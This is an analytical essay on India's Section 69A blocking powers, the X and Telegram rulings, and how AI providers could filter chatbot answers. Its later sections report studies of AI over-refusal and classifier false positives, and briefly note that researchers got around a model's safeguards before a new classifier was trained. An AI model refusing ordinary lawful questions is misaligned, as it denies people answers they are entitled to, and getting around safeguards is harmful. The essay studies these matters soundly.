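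An AI provider could be subject to blocking orders and still have no safe harbour. *India AI Governance Guidelines* notes that Section 79 protects intermediaries only if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content. It concludes that many systems that generate or modify content would probably not qualify. Section 69A has no such conditions. A court could therefore hold that a provider is an intermediary because it provides "any service" relating to a user's prompt, but that it loses immunity because it writes the answer. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* reports that in July 2026 the government was reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all. Removing safe harbour would not, by itself, exempt them from Section 69A.

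Originator status might improve a company's right to a hearing. On social media, officials can notify the platform without notifying the author, but an AI provider that is an originator is both author and host. It could claim notice as the "person" in Rule 8, which the Supreme Court read as the originator in *Shreya Singhal*, even if the order were addressed to someone else, such as an internet provider. An emergency order would still come without a prior hearing, and the rule does not require notice to users who would have asked for the blocked output.

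### Internet providers and app stores

The government can also restrict an AI service without sending its provider an order. The Act's definition of an intermediary names internet service providers, and MeitY can direct them to block a chatbot's web address. The definition does not name app stores, but they seem to fall within it because they store and distribute apps on behalf of developers, and the Act counts computer programmes as information.

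Officials have used both routes against other services. In June 2026, telecom operators blocked Telegram, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, after a Section 69A order, according to Prokerala's *Indian telcos block Telegram; Apple and Google delist app following govt order* (2026). *Why Does India Keep Banning Apps?* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces the section's use against popular apps back to TikTok in 2020.

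The messaging app Bitchat is a closer parallel for AI services whose providers are hard to reach. Users' phones pass messages to one another by Bluetooth, with no central server, so there is no intermediary company to serve with an order. In July 2026 the government told the code-sharing site GitHub to disable three web addresses connected with the app. Officials said the app's design allowed anonymous communication that avoided lawful surveillance, according to ANI's *India Orders GitHub to Block Bitchat App* (2026).

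In early October Apple removed Bitchat from its Indian store, but the app stayed available in other countries. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Apple removes Bitchat from India App Store after MeitY order* that Jack Dorsey, the app's developer, published an email in which Apple attributed the removal to Section 69A. Apple wrote in the email that MeitY considered some of the app's content illegal in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026).

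The same approach could work against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, no provider sees the question or the answer. But the site that hosts the files for the developer is an intermediary, and officials could order it to block downloads in India. People who already had the files could keep using them.

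These powers give the government leverage over an AI provider even if the provider is an originator. MeitY might be unable to order the provider to filter one answer, but it could threaten to cut off the whole service, and a company with many Indian users might well agree to filter the answer to avoid that. The threat is more credible against a stand-alone chatbot than against one built into a widely used search engine or social network, because blocking the chatbot could mean blocking the rest of the site too. Cutting off a model developer's API would also disable the Indian products that depend on it.

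There appears to be no public report of India blocking an AI service under Section 69A. Orders are confidential, but users would notice if a popular chatbot stopped loading, so the government probably has not blocked one. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that it has not ordered a provider to suppress particular answers, because users would be less likely to notice.

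## What an order can require to be blocked

An AI provider that accepts it is an intermediary can still object that an order goes beyond what Section 69A allows. The section lets the government block "information", and the standard request form is written as if this meant a particular page or post. Two High Court judges have since read the word much more broadly. In 2023 one let the government block whole Twitter accounts, including posts the users had not yet written. In June 2026 the other let it block all of Telegram for six days. Neither case concerned AI, but officials could draw on the two rulings for most of the arguments they would need for an order about a chatbot's answers.

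### Whole accounts and future posts

Twitter, now X, sued over ten blocking orders that MeitY issued between February 2021 and February 2022. The orders covered 1,474 accounts and 175 tweets, according to the Karnataka High Court's *X Corp. v. Union of India* (2023), though the company challenged only 39 of the listed web addresses. The order of 4 February 2021 accounted for 1,178 of the accounts. The totals exclude an order of 2 February 2021, which listed 256 web addresses and a hashtag. Blocking a hashtag comes closer to blocking a subject than anything else in the orders, because any user can add the same hashtag to a new post.

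The template for such orders that the government gave the court directs Twitter to block the accounts and web addresses in an attached list, and officials have to justify each entry. Most chatbot answers have no web address that an official could list.

X argued that blocking an account, unlike blocking a tweet, also restrains future speech that may be harmless. Its lawyers relied on the wording of Section 69A, which covers information "generated, transmitted, received, stored or hosted". They read these verbs as past tense, which would let the government block only what a user had already posted.

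Justice Krishna Dixit called this grammatical argument far-fetched. The same verb forms also appear in the present perfect and future perfect, he wrote, and "the rules of grammar cannot jettison the rules of law". He looked instead at what Parliament was trying to achieve. According to the law firm AZB & Partners' note on the case, *Key takeaways from an Indian state court’s scrutiny of government orders* (2023), he thought a user who lost only one post might adopt a "better luck next time" attitude. He therefore held that the blocking power is preventive as well as penal and curative.

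He was probably right about the grammar. The verbs work as adjectives, much as a ban on selling "goods imported without a licence" also covers goods that arrive next year. Information "hosted" on a computer can mean whatever is there when the block takes effect. But even on that reading, the information has to exist by the time anyone blocks it. When X withholds an account in India, the user can usually keep posting and readers abroad can see the posts, so each post exists before X hides it from users in India. A model that declines to answer never generates the answer. An AI provider could therefore accept the Karnataka ruling and still argue that "do not generate this" is a different instruction from "block what you have generated".

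AZB & Partners criticises the ruling for leaving the threshold for blocking an account unclear. The judge found that the users had repeatedly posted offending material, but he did not say how long such a pattern must last. He accepted the loss of harmless posts because he thought it impractical to separate them from the rest. He also said blocks could be indefinite and that courts should defer to the government on sovereignty and security. SpicyIP's *Karnataka HC Rules Against Twitter’s Plea* (2023) warns that the judgment could dramatically increase the government's freedom to censor.

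According to the judgment, X asked the Review Committee in June 2022 to lift eleven account blocks, and the government lifted ten. This suggests that officials had used account blocks too readily, and that the review procedure can work when a company presses its case.

The judge also held that officials need not notify the users, as JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023) reports. He read the "or" in Rule 8's phrase "person or intermediary" literally, although he had just refused to read the verbs in Section 69A that way. The government had argued that a warning might make users more aggressive or prompt them to switch accounts, according to LiveLaw, a legal news site. That reason hardly applies to a chatbot, because it has no separate author to warn. In December 2023 AZB & Partners was still waiting to see whether an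 appellate bench would accept the ruling on accounts.

### The Telegram order

On 3 May 2026 India held NEET-UG, the national entrance examination for medical and dental degrees. Allegations of a leaked paper followed. The National Testing Agency, which runs the examination, cancelled it on 12 May and set a new one for 21 June, according to Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm that has published a critique of the case. About 2.2 million candidates were due to sit the new examination.

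Most of the remaining facts come from the Delhi High Court's *Telegram FZ LLC v. Union of India* (2026). On 21 May the agency complained to MeitY about Telegram, where the operators of channels with names such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET" were asking families for between a few thousand and several hundred thousand rupees for what they claimed was the new paper. Officials met the company on 3 June and sent it a list of channels, accounts and bots on 9 June.

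It is not clear how much of this Telegram removed before the block. In one passage of the judgment, the company tells MeitY that it has taken the listed items down. In another, its lawyers say that it disabled 900 of the 1,300 listed addresses, apparently after the blocking order. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote on 16 June that it had removed hundreds of channels in the previous few weeks. The government did not deny the removals, but complained that channel operators kept backup channels ready and moved their subscribers across whenever Telegram closed one.

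Officials also worried about message editing, because an edited message kept its original timestamp. Tech Policy Press describes the alleged trick, in which a fraudster could add the real exam paper to an old message after the exam to fake evidence of a leak.

On 16 June, MeitY used the emergency procedure to order that Telegram be blocked across India within one hour, with the block to last until 22 June. It also told the company to disable message editing until 30 June, and had the telecommunications department instruct internet providers and app stores to cut off access. The committee heard Telegram the next day, and the Secretary confirmed the order on 18 June. The court heard Telegram's challenge that day and dismissed it on 19 June.

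Examination fraud is not a listed ground under Section 69A, so MeitY relied mainly on public order. It argued that false claims about a leak could cause panic and unrest among students, as had already happened once that year, and the judge agreed. The interim order also cited the sovereignty and integrity of India. It referred to preventing the "commission" of offences related to public order, whereas the section mentions only incitement to commit them. The final order corrected this. It also cited other misuse of Telegram, including deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which are not listed grounds either.

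### Whether a platform is "information"

Telegram argued that Section 69A lets MeitY block particular information on a service but not the service itself. Justice Tejas Karia disagreed. The Act's definition of "information" includes computer programmes, and an app is one, so he saw "no reason to exclude an application or platform". He added that limiting "information" to accounts, channels, posts and files would unduly narrow the section and might leave it with no purpose.

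That last point is weak. Before the Telegram case, officials were issuing thousands of orders a year, and a power limited to posts and accounts would have covered many of them.

Critics mostly dispute the definition of "information". Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, argues that data, text, images and code are formats that information can take, whereas a platform carries it. He considers a platform a "computer resource", the Act's term for the systems that hold information. Nishith Desai Associates agrees, and points out that the Act's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". The firm also notes that users send messages through Telegram and do not send Telegram itself. Bar and Bench's *The Telegram ban order misses the tech-law nuance* accepts that the government may demand very fast removal under Section 69A, but only of a channel, post or other item that it has identified.

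The Act's definition of a computer resource also includes data and software, so the distinction between information and computer resources is less clear than the critics suggest. The same program could be either, depending on the context. When Apple offers the Telegram app for download, it is natural to call the app information stored on Apple's computers. Telegram seems better described as a computer resource when people exchange messages through its servers. The judge's reading therefore suits the direction to app stores better than the direction to internet providers to cut off a running service.

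Narayan also finds it hard to believe that such a large power went undiscovered for eighteen years. But India banned TikTok in 2020, and Verfassungsblog (2024) describes a legal challenge to another app ban that came to light in May 2023. What was new in 2026 was that a court approved a block on an entire platform.

In *From Post To Platform*, Singh (2026) takes a position between the court and its critics. He thinks the text can support the ruling but that the judge supplied no limiting principle. This seems right, because every online service runs on software. If that is enough to make a service "information", the word excludes no online service, and any limit has to come from the listed grounds or from proportionality. Saruparia (2026), in *When 'Information' Swallowed Platform*, adds that a court's reasoning still applies after the emergency that prompted it has ended.

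### Whether a narrower order would have worked

The proportionality test comes from *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on the internet shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir. Before restricting a fundamental right, the government must identify a legitimate goal and consider the alternatives. It may then use only the least restrictive measure the circumstances allow. It must have enough evidence for its decision, and courts must be able to review that decision. The restriction must not last longer or cover a wider area than the emergency requires.

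Justice Karia held that MeitY had met this test. The block on Telegram was meant to prevent fraud and disorder around an examination and was due to end the day after it. Removing individual channels had not worked, because Telegram's design let operators replace them quickly and keep their subscribers. He concluded that blocking a service with about 150 million Indian users was the least restrictive measure available.

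Nishith Desai Associates accepts that the goal was legitimate but says the judge never properly compared the block with other options. Officials had shown that ordinary channel removals were failing, which does not prove that every narrower measure would fail. The firm suggests several that they could have tried:

- hiding examination-related channels and bots from Telegram's search
- stopping known administrators from creating new public channels
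- disabling invite links and forwarding from identified scam networks
- tracing operators through phone numbers, IP addresses and account records
- freezing the bank accounts and payment codes that the fraudsters used

Tracing people who use burner accounts can take a long time, and by 16 June the examination was five days away. But the testing agency had first complained on 21 May, almost four weeks earlier. Hiding channels from search or freezing payments would probably have been quicker than identifying the operators, and the judgment does not explain why such steps would have been inadequate.

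The firm also argues, less convincingly, that the fraudsters were the most likely to get around the block with a VPN. The scheme needed an audience of ordinary students, many of whom would not have used a VPN to follow a channel, so the block could have reduced the fraud even if every operator evaded it.

The firm's two criticisms are in some tension. Hiding channels from search and freezing the creation of new ones change how Telegram works. If Section 69A covers only identified pieces of information, as the firm argues, MeitY may have had no power under that section to order these milder measures. A narrow reading of the statute protects services from a total block, but it also rules out some less drastic alternatives.

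MeitY's committee answered all such proposals by finding that "granular filtration is technically impossible at this scale". In *Anuradha Bhasin*, according to Nishith Desai Associates, the Supreme Court warned that accepting this kind of claim without scrutiny would give the government a "free pass" to impose complete blocks whenever targeted ones were difficult. The Court also said that Section 69A allows the blocking of particular content or websites but not a general restriction on internet access. Telegram is a single service, so blocking it did not plainly breach that limit.

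The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings do not bind India, reached a different result in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* in 2015. Turkey had blocked all of YouTube over a small number of videos. As Nishith Desai Associates explains, the court held that Turkish law allowed action against specific content but did not justify blocking the whole platform.

There appears to be no public report that Telegram appealed. The block was due to end three days after the judgment, so the company had less reason to do so. As in Karnataka, a single judge decided the case, and a larger bench or the Supreme Court could still disagree. Until one does, MeitY can cite the judgment to defend blocking any service that runs on software.

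### A claim about a border clash

A hypothetical case shows how these rulings might apply to AI. Suppose Indian troops clash with a neighbouring country's army. The government says its troops held every outpost, but an AI service keeps telling users that they lost one. MeitY wants the service to stop giving that answer. Assume that the provider is an intermediary for its answers, or does not dispute that it is one.

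Whether or not the claim is true, MeitY would have to connect it to a listed ground. Details of where troops are now would fall fairly clearly under the defence of India. A story that local residents had helped the enemy might threaten public order. A bare statement that an outpost changed hands last week is harder to fit under a listed ground, because the main harm may be embarrassment. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security, so a judge might well give MeitY more latitude here than over an examination.

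Section 69A does not list defamation or sexual deepfakes as grounds for blocking. If the chatbot falsely accused a named colonel of desertion, or produced a sexual deepfake of him, MeitY could order blocking only if it also showed a listed ground, such as a threat to public order.

MeitY could write its order in at least five ways:

| Possible order | Does the information exist yet? | Is it for "access by the public"? | Could a listed ground apply? |
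|---|---|---|---|
| Block a published reply at a web address | Yes | Yes | Yes, depending on the wording |
| Block one answer in a private chat | Yes, if the provider stored it | Doubtful | Hard to show for a single reader |
| Block every future answer that makes the claim | No | Probably, taken together | To some answers but not others |
| Switch off the chatbot's web search | The software does | Probably | Only if search is spreading the claim |
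| Block the whole service | The software does | Yes | Yes, but to very few of its answers |

A published reply is the easiest case. If a user replied to a public post on X to ask Grok about the clash, Grok's answer would have its own web address, and an official could request a block as for any other post. But the order would achieve little, because Grok could give the same answer to the next person who asked.

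An answer in a private chat also exists, at least while the provider stores it, but Section 69A only allows blocking "for access by the public". A conversation that only one user can open is not accessible to the public in the ordinary sense of those words. MeitY could reply that the service is open to everyone and that each user is a member of the public. The Telegram judgment gives this some support, since the block cut people off from their private messages as well as from public channels. But Justice Karia was considering access to the platform as a whole and did not say that a single private message is open to the public. MeitY would also have little reason to seek such an order, because it would normally learn of the answer only if the user shared it, and blocking the shared copy would then be more useful.

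MeitY most wants the third order, which would cover answers the model has not yet written. The Karnataka ruling is its best authority, because Justice Dixit allowed officials to act against future posts when an account had a record of offending ones. A chatbot that has made the same claim to thousands of users resembles such an account, and its next answer may be easier to predict than a person's next post. The Blocking Rules also offer some support. They require the committee to examine "printed sample information", which could suggest that officials may show it a few examples of what they want blocked. LiveLaw's *Telegram Ban Challenged* (2026) reports that the judge in the Telegram hearing mentioned dynamic injunctions, which are court orders that extend to new copies of blocked material as they appear. MeitY could argue that a reworded chatbot answer is another copy.

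In the Twitter case, officials named an existing account, and X could carry out the order without reading anything its owner wrote, but an order about a chatbot's future answers has to describe them by their meaning. An order covering "the border clash" would stop the chatbot from repeating even the government's own statements. A narrower order, covering only the claim that India lost an outpost, could still block an honest reply to a user who asked what the government had denied, because the reply would have to mention the claim. No listed ground would justify blocking that reply. MeitY could reduce the problem by limiting the order to answers that present the claim as fact, although the provider would then have to judge each answer. MeitY could not use Section 69A to make the chatbot give the official version instead, because the section only lets it block information.

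Disabling a feature avoids some of these problems. If the chatbot was finding the claim in foreign news reports, MeitY could order the provider to switch off web search for Indian users for two weeks. The ban on editing Telegram messages is a direct precedent, and it was due to run for eight days after the platform block ended. Justice Karia upheld it as proportionate, but he did not explain which words in Section 69A allow the government to order a feature disabled. Switching off web search fits the section slightly better than switching off editing because it keeps information from the public. But most of that information would have nothing to do with the border, and the order would be pointless if the model had learned the claim in training.

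Under the Telegram judgment, MeitY has its clearest textual basis for the most drastic order, which is to block an entire AI service. An AI service is software and a model's trained parameters are data, so both count as "information" on Justice Karia's reading. Because both already exist, officials could order the service blocked without having to show that they can block future answers. They could then offer to lift the block once the provider had filtered out the claim.

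The provider could challenge this as disproportionate. The Telegram block lasted six days and was tied to an examination with a fixed date, whereas a border dispute may go on for years. Questions about the claim would also be a tiny share of what people ask a general chatbot. But the provider would have to be careful about what it told the committee. Telegram's lawyers argued that automated moderation has limits because so much depends on context, and the government replied that a service unable to prevent misuse could not rely on proportionality. An AI provider that said it could not reliably filter one claim would risk the same reply, and if it said it could, MeitY would probably order it to do so.

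## How web blocking and AI output filtering work

An internet provider can block a website by name, without reading its content. An AI provider that has to block one claim about a border clash must judge the meaning of questions and answers, and it will misjudge some of them. Web blocking is older, and researchers have measured how Indian companies apply it. Their results give some idea of what happens when a government leaves private firms to carry out its orders.

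### Blocking by internet providers

When a user in Delhi types the address of a news site into a browser, the browser requests the site's numerical address from a Domain Name System (DNS) server, usually one run by the user's internet provider. If the provider has put the site on its blocklist, the server returns an error or a false address and the page doesn't load. Some providers also intercept lookups sent to other DNS servers and return a false reply. DNS blocking works against any service with a web address, including a chatbot. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) cites a study that used DNS lookups to show that Russia and China block some AI platforms.

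If the lookup succeeds, the browser contacts the site. On an unencrypted connection, the provider can read which site and page the browser requests, and can cut the connection or send a notice instead. Encryption hides the page but usually not the site's name. One machine may host many sites, so the browser's opening message names the one it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A provider can read that field and drop the connection for a blocked site. *How India Censors the Web* (Singh, Grover and Bansal, 2019) found that Jio, then the provider for about half of India's internet users, blocked 2,951 sites this way. Jio could not show a notice with this method, so its customers saw only a failed connection.

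A DNS lookup and an SNI field both reveal the site but not the page, so when an order lists a single article on an encrypted site, an internet provider can generally block only the whole site or nothing. Blocking the site's IP address would often block unrelated sites too, because they share it. Singh and colleagues found no provider doing this, but *CensorWatch* (Katira, Grover and colleagues, 2023) mentions at least two later cases in which the government asked for it.

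### Withholding a post in one country

A social network keeps posts on its own computers, so it can block a single post. Its staff mark the post as unavailable in India. When someone's app requests the post, the network estimates the user's country, mainly from the IP address, and shows a notice instead if the user seems to be in India. Staff can restore the post by removing the mark. This is the most precise of the web methods, and it suits the standard request form, on which the requester supplies a hyperlink and a copy of the material.

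The precision of a location-based block depends on knowing where the user is. In 98 of 331 test runs in the CensorWatch study, the volunteer's IP address indicated a different Indian state from the one the volunteer reported. Companies can identify a user's country more reliably than their state, so a national block is practical, but a block confined to one state, such as Manipur, would often miss users there or affect users elsewhere.

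Limiting a block by nationality is much harder than limiting it by location. In June 2026 the US government required the AI company Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A blocking order under Section 69A would normally need only the user's location.

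### How Indian providers differ

Indian law does not specify which blocking method internet providers must use, and each provider maintains its own blocklist. Tech Policy Press' *India's Decentralized System of Internet Censorship* contrasts this with China's centralised "Great Firewall".

Singh and colleagues collected 4,379 working sites from published and leaked government orders, court orders and user reports. They then tested the sites on six providers that together served almost 99% of India's internet subscribers. Of these sites, 4,033 were blocked by at least one provider, but all six providers blocked only 1,115, or about 28% of those. The provider ACT blocked 3,721 sites and Airtel blocked 1,892. For 215 sites, only one provider blocked access, so either that provider acted without an order or the other five ignored one. Providers' licences include net-neutrality terms that forbid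 arbitrary blocking, so some providers may have breached their licences.

In CensorWatch, Katira and colleagues extended the tests to 71 networks, using an app that volunteers ran on their phones. They found that 64 of the networks inspected unencrypted requests, but browsers by then encrypted more than 90% of web connections, so much of this blocking had little effect. The larger providers were more likely to use DNS or SNI.

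They also found that blocks tend to outlast the orders behind them. In November 2018 the Madras High Court ordered providers to block 3,745 sites for sixteen days to protect a new film, *2.0*, from piracy. The producers later withdrew the case, but at least one network was still blocking 2,370 of the sites when volunteers tested them. Other orders may explain some of these blocks, but are less likely to explain why three of 63 networks still blocked the campaign group Avaaz after the telecommunications department had told providers to unblock it.

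The largest study so far is *Poisoned Wells*, by the security researcher Karan Saini, which he describes in the Internet Governance Project's *India's Crude Internet Censorship Regime* (2026). During 2025 he looked up 294 million domain names on the DNS servers of six providers. At least one provider blocked 43,083 of them, and all six blocked 1,414 of those, or about 3%. The small overlap does not show that agreement between providers has fallen sharply since Singh and colleagues measured it, because Saini tested only DNS blocking. A provider that blocked a site only through SNI would appear not to block it. His six providers were also a different group, which included the regional firm You Broadband, according to Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* (2026).

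Agreement among providers varied with the subject. All six blocked the same 38.6% of terrorism-related domains but only 0.53% of pornographic ones, according to ThePrint's *India has currently blocked at least 43,000 domains* (2026). Most of the blocked sites offered piracy, file sharing, pornography or gambling, which have little to do with the grounds in Section 69A. Providers may therefore follow Section 69A orders more consistently than the overall figures suggest. All six blocked The Kashmir Walla, a news outlet in Srinagar, after a government order in 2023.

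Some blocks were plainly mistakes. Airtel blocked every address ending in .yokohama, including ones that do not exist. The state-owned provider MTNL blocked the messaging service Slack and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to a large share of the world's websites. Saini thinks MTNL applied a blocklist meant for government offices to ordinary customers.

A company other than the customer's own internet provider can also block a request. *Pathfinder* (2024) traced requests for the same test site from one location in India. Those that travelled through Airtel's network hit a block page, while those that travelled through Tata Communications reached the site.

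These companies worked from lists of names, which leave very little to interpretation. AI providers would have to interpret a description of a claim, so their results would probably differ even more.

### One question to a chatbot

Suppose a user in Delhi asks a chatbot, "Did India lose an outpost in last week's clash?" and MeitY has ordered the provider to stop the chatbot from saying that India did. The provider could act at six points between the question and the finished answer. The installation times below are rough estimates for a company that already runs such systems.

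| Where the provider acts | Time to install | Can it apply only in India? | What else it would probably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Minutes to hours | Yes | Any text containing the words, including official denials |
| Classifier on the question | Days to weeks | Yes | Lawful questions about the clash |
| Instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | Yes | Related subjects, unpredictably |
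| Filtered web search | Minutes to hours | Yes | Everything else on the excluded pages |
| Training the model to refuse | Weeks or longer | Only with a separate version | Harmless tasks such as translating a news report |
| Classifier on the answer | Days to weeks | Yes | Lawful answers that mention the claim |

A word-list filter checks text for banned words or phrases. In a well-known example from late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to print the name David Mayer. It did the same with several other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false statement about him. The answers stopped partway through, which suggests that a separate program was checking the text as the model wrote it. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name Mayer by mistake, and it soon let ChatGPT print the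 name again. A filter like this also blocks harmless sentences about anyone who shares a listed name.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that scores how likely text is to fall into a prohibited category. The provider sets a threshold and stops anything that scores above it. Checking only the user's question would work badly for MeitY's order, because a user who asks what happened on the border last week might get an answer that mentions an outpost. The provider would have to stop that neutral question too, or wait and check the answer.

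The provider can also add instructions that the model reads before the user's question, such as not to say that India lost an outpost. These take only minutes to write, but models do not follow instructions perfectly, and one that avoids mentioning the outpost may avoid the whole clash. Instructions can also be selective. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's launch document for Fable 5, which described three ways the company could limit the model's help with building rival AI systems: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it was running, or applying light additional training. Users would not have seen any of this. Anthropic later reversed the policy.

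Web search probably matters most for a clash that happened last week, because a model that finished training months ago has no information about it and depends on search results. The provider can exclude particular pages or sites from the results for Indian users, much as OpenAI withheld links to IndiaMART. Excluding a whole site would remove the claim along with everything else the site had published.

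A provider trains a model to refuse by showing it many examples of refusals and adjusting its parameters. The same parameters normally serve every country, so an Indian order could change answers in Kenya unless the provider ran a separate version for India. Training can also make a model refuse harmless work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studies this with tasks such as translating, rephrasing or judging the tone of a text, which are harmless even if the text is not. For example, a model might refuse to translate a foreign report on the clash into Hindi for a journalist.

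Refusal rates vary widely between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at telling them apart, refusing 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Such refusals can come from a filter around the model as well as from its training.

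A classifier that checks a model's answer works best when it also reads the question. "Yes, one" is harmless by itself, but it is what MeitY wants to stop if the user has asked how many outposts India lost. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a classifier that reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing, so it can cut an answer off partway.

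The provider must then decide what the user sees. When its classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 passes the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. That makes sense for hacking, where the weaker model can do less harm. It would not help with the claim about the outpost, which a weaker model could repeat just as well.

These measures are easiest to limit to India when users deal directly with the model's developer. If a travel agency runs its chatbot on another company's model, the developer may see only the IP address of the agency's server. If that server were in Singapore, an Indian customer's questions would appear to come from Singapore, and the developer would have to rely on the agency to say where its customers were.

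### What a provider can do by the deadline

MeitY allowed one hour for the Telegram block. In an hour, an AI provider could add a word list, new instructions or a search filter, or switch off the service, but it could not train and test a new classifier.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long that takes. The US restrictions of 12 June followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. By 30 June, eighteen days later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A small Indian start-up would probably need longer, since Anthropic already had a large team on this work, having doubled the staff assigned to it in the month before launch.

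At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model, because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training examples and retraining. During those weeks, even people with questions about their lab results had to use the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the narrower classifier reduced diversions by about 85%. A provider under a blocking order would probably also start with a broad filter, and it would need a reason to narrow it. Anthropic narrowed its filter because customers were complaining and it wanted them to use the product. A provider might feel less pressure to do this for a political subject that few customers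 ask about.

Old filters could also linger, as the blocks on the film-piracy sites did. Staff can delete an entry from a word list in minutes if someone remembers it is there. A refusal learned in training is harder to remove, because the company has to retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed.

### Error rates and costs

Most of the error rates that developers have reported are for weapons and hacking, where experts can say fairly precisely what a model should not explain. The best classifiers now block very few ordinary queries. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025 and recorded what it would have refused. It flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any queries that were dangerous, so the error rate on harmless ones can hardly be higher than that. Anthropic's system from a year earlier had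 refused 0.38% of queries and added 23% to the computing required.

The savings come mainly from a probe, a small formula that works on numbers the main model has already computed while processing the text. In its simplest form, the score is σ(w·x + b), where x is those numbers, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring words, so one alarming word does not normally stop an answer, although it would with a word list. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The system uses 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's own version of the earlier design. If that version also added about 23% to the computing power needed, the new system adds less than 1%, though the two papers did not measure exactly the same thing.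 Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its newer Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports similar savings, with probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a full language model. The researchers tested several classifiers on prompts about hacking and on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The results below are for short prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses AI to design programs, in this case a probe.

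| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

Errors are concentrated among harmless questions that resemble the ones a filter is meant to block. Every classifier in the table was at least nine times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the same pattern in chemistry, where Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general test but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem is limited ability, which should improve with better models. But the breadth of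 what a filter blocks also matters. When independent testers ran Fable 5 with its safeguards on, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because most sessions don't involve advanced science.

Google's researchers deliberately accepted this pattern. When they set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. That is reasonable for a company that wants to stop hackers without annoying everyone else. But if a filter tuned this way targeted a political claim, it would make most of its mistakes on questions from journalists, historians and people checking a rumour, because their questions most resemble the target.

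### Why most stops could be wrong

When the targeted queries are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can stop more queries wrongly than correctly. A hypothetical service might answer 100 million queries a day, of which a blocking order covers 1,000. If the provider's filter catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest, it stops 950 queries correctly and about 100,000 wrongly each day.

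- Correct stops: 95% of 1,000, which is 950.
- Wrong stops: 0.1% of 99,999,000, which is about 100,000.

Fewer than one stop in a hundred is correct, and the filter still misses 50 answers that the order covers. If a share p of queries is covered, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly stops a share f of the rest, the share of stops that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, this share depends far more on f than on c. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct stops.

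Better classifiers reduce f. If f is 0.05%, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's system flags traffic, wrong stops fall to about 50,000, which is still more than fifty for each correct one. For half of the stops to be correct, the filter could wrongly stop only about one in 105,000 harmless queries.

The provider can wrongly stop fewer queries by narrowing what it checks. Suppose 200,000 of the day's queries are about the border clash, including all 1,000 that the order covers. A first filter that uses little compute picks out those 200,000 and lets the rest through, and a more careful classifier then checks them. If the classifier wrongly stops 7% of the lawful ones, about the rate at which Google's selected probe flagged harmless security questions, it makes about 14,000 wrong stops. At 1%, it makes about 2,000, or roughly two for each correct stop.

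Fewer people lose an answer this way, but all of them were asking about the clash. If errors at the original 0.1% rate were spread evenly, a cook or a programmer would occasionally get a needless refusal. In practice, a single filter's errors would also cluster, since they tend to fall on material similar to what it targets. A company could therefore report a very low error rate for its whole service while suppressing a large share of lawful answers on one subject.

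A narrow order also gives the classifier a clearer rule. Developers can write examples that separate "India lost the outpost" from "the government denies losing the outpost". Writing examples for an order against answers that "harm public order" would be much harder, because whether an answer does so depends partly on events outside the conversation.

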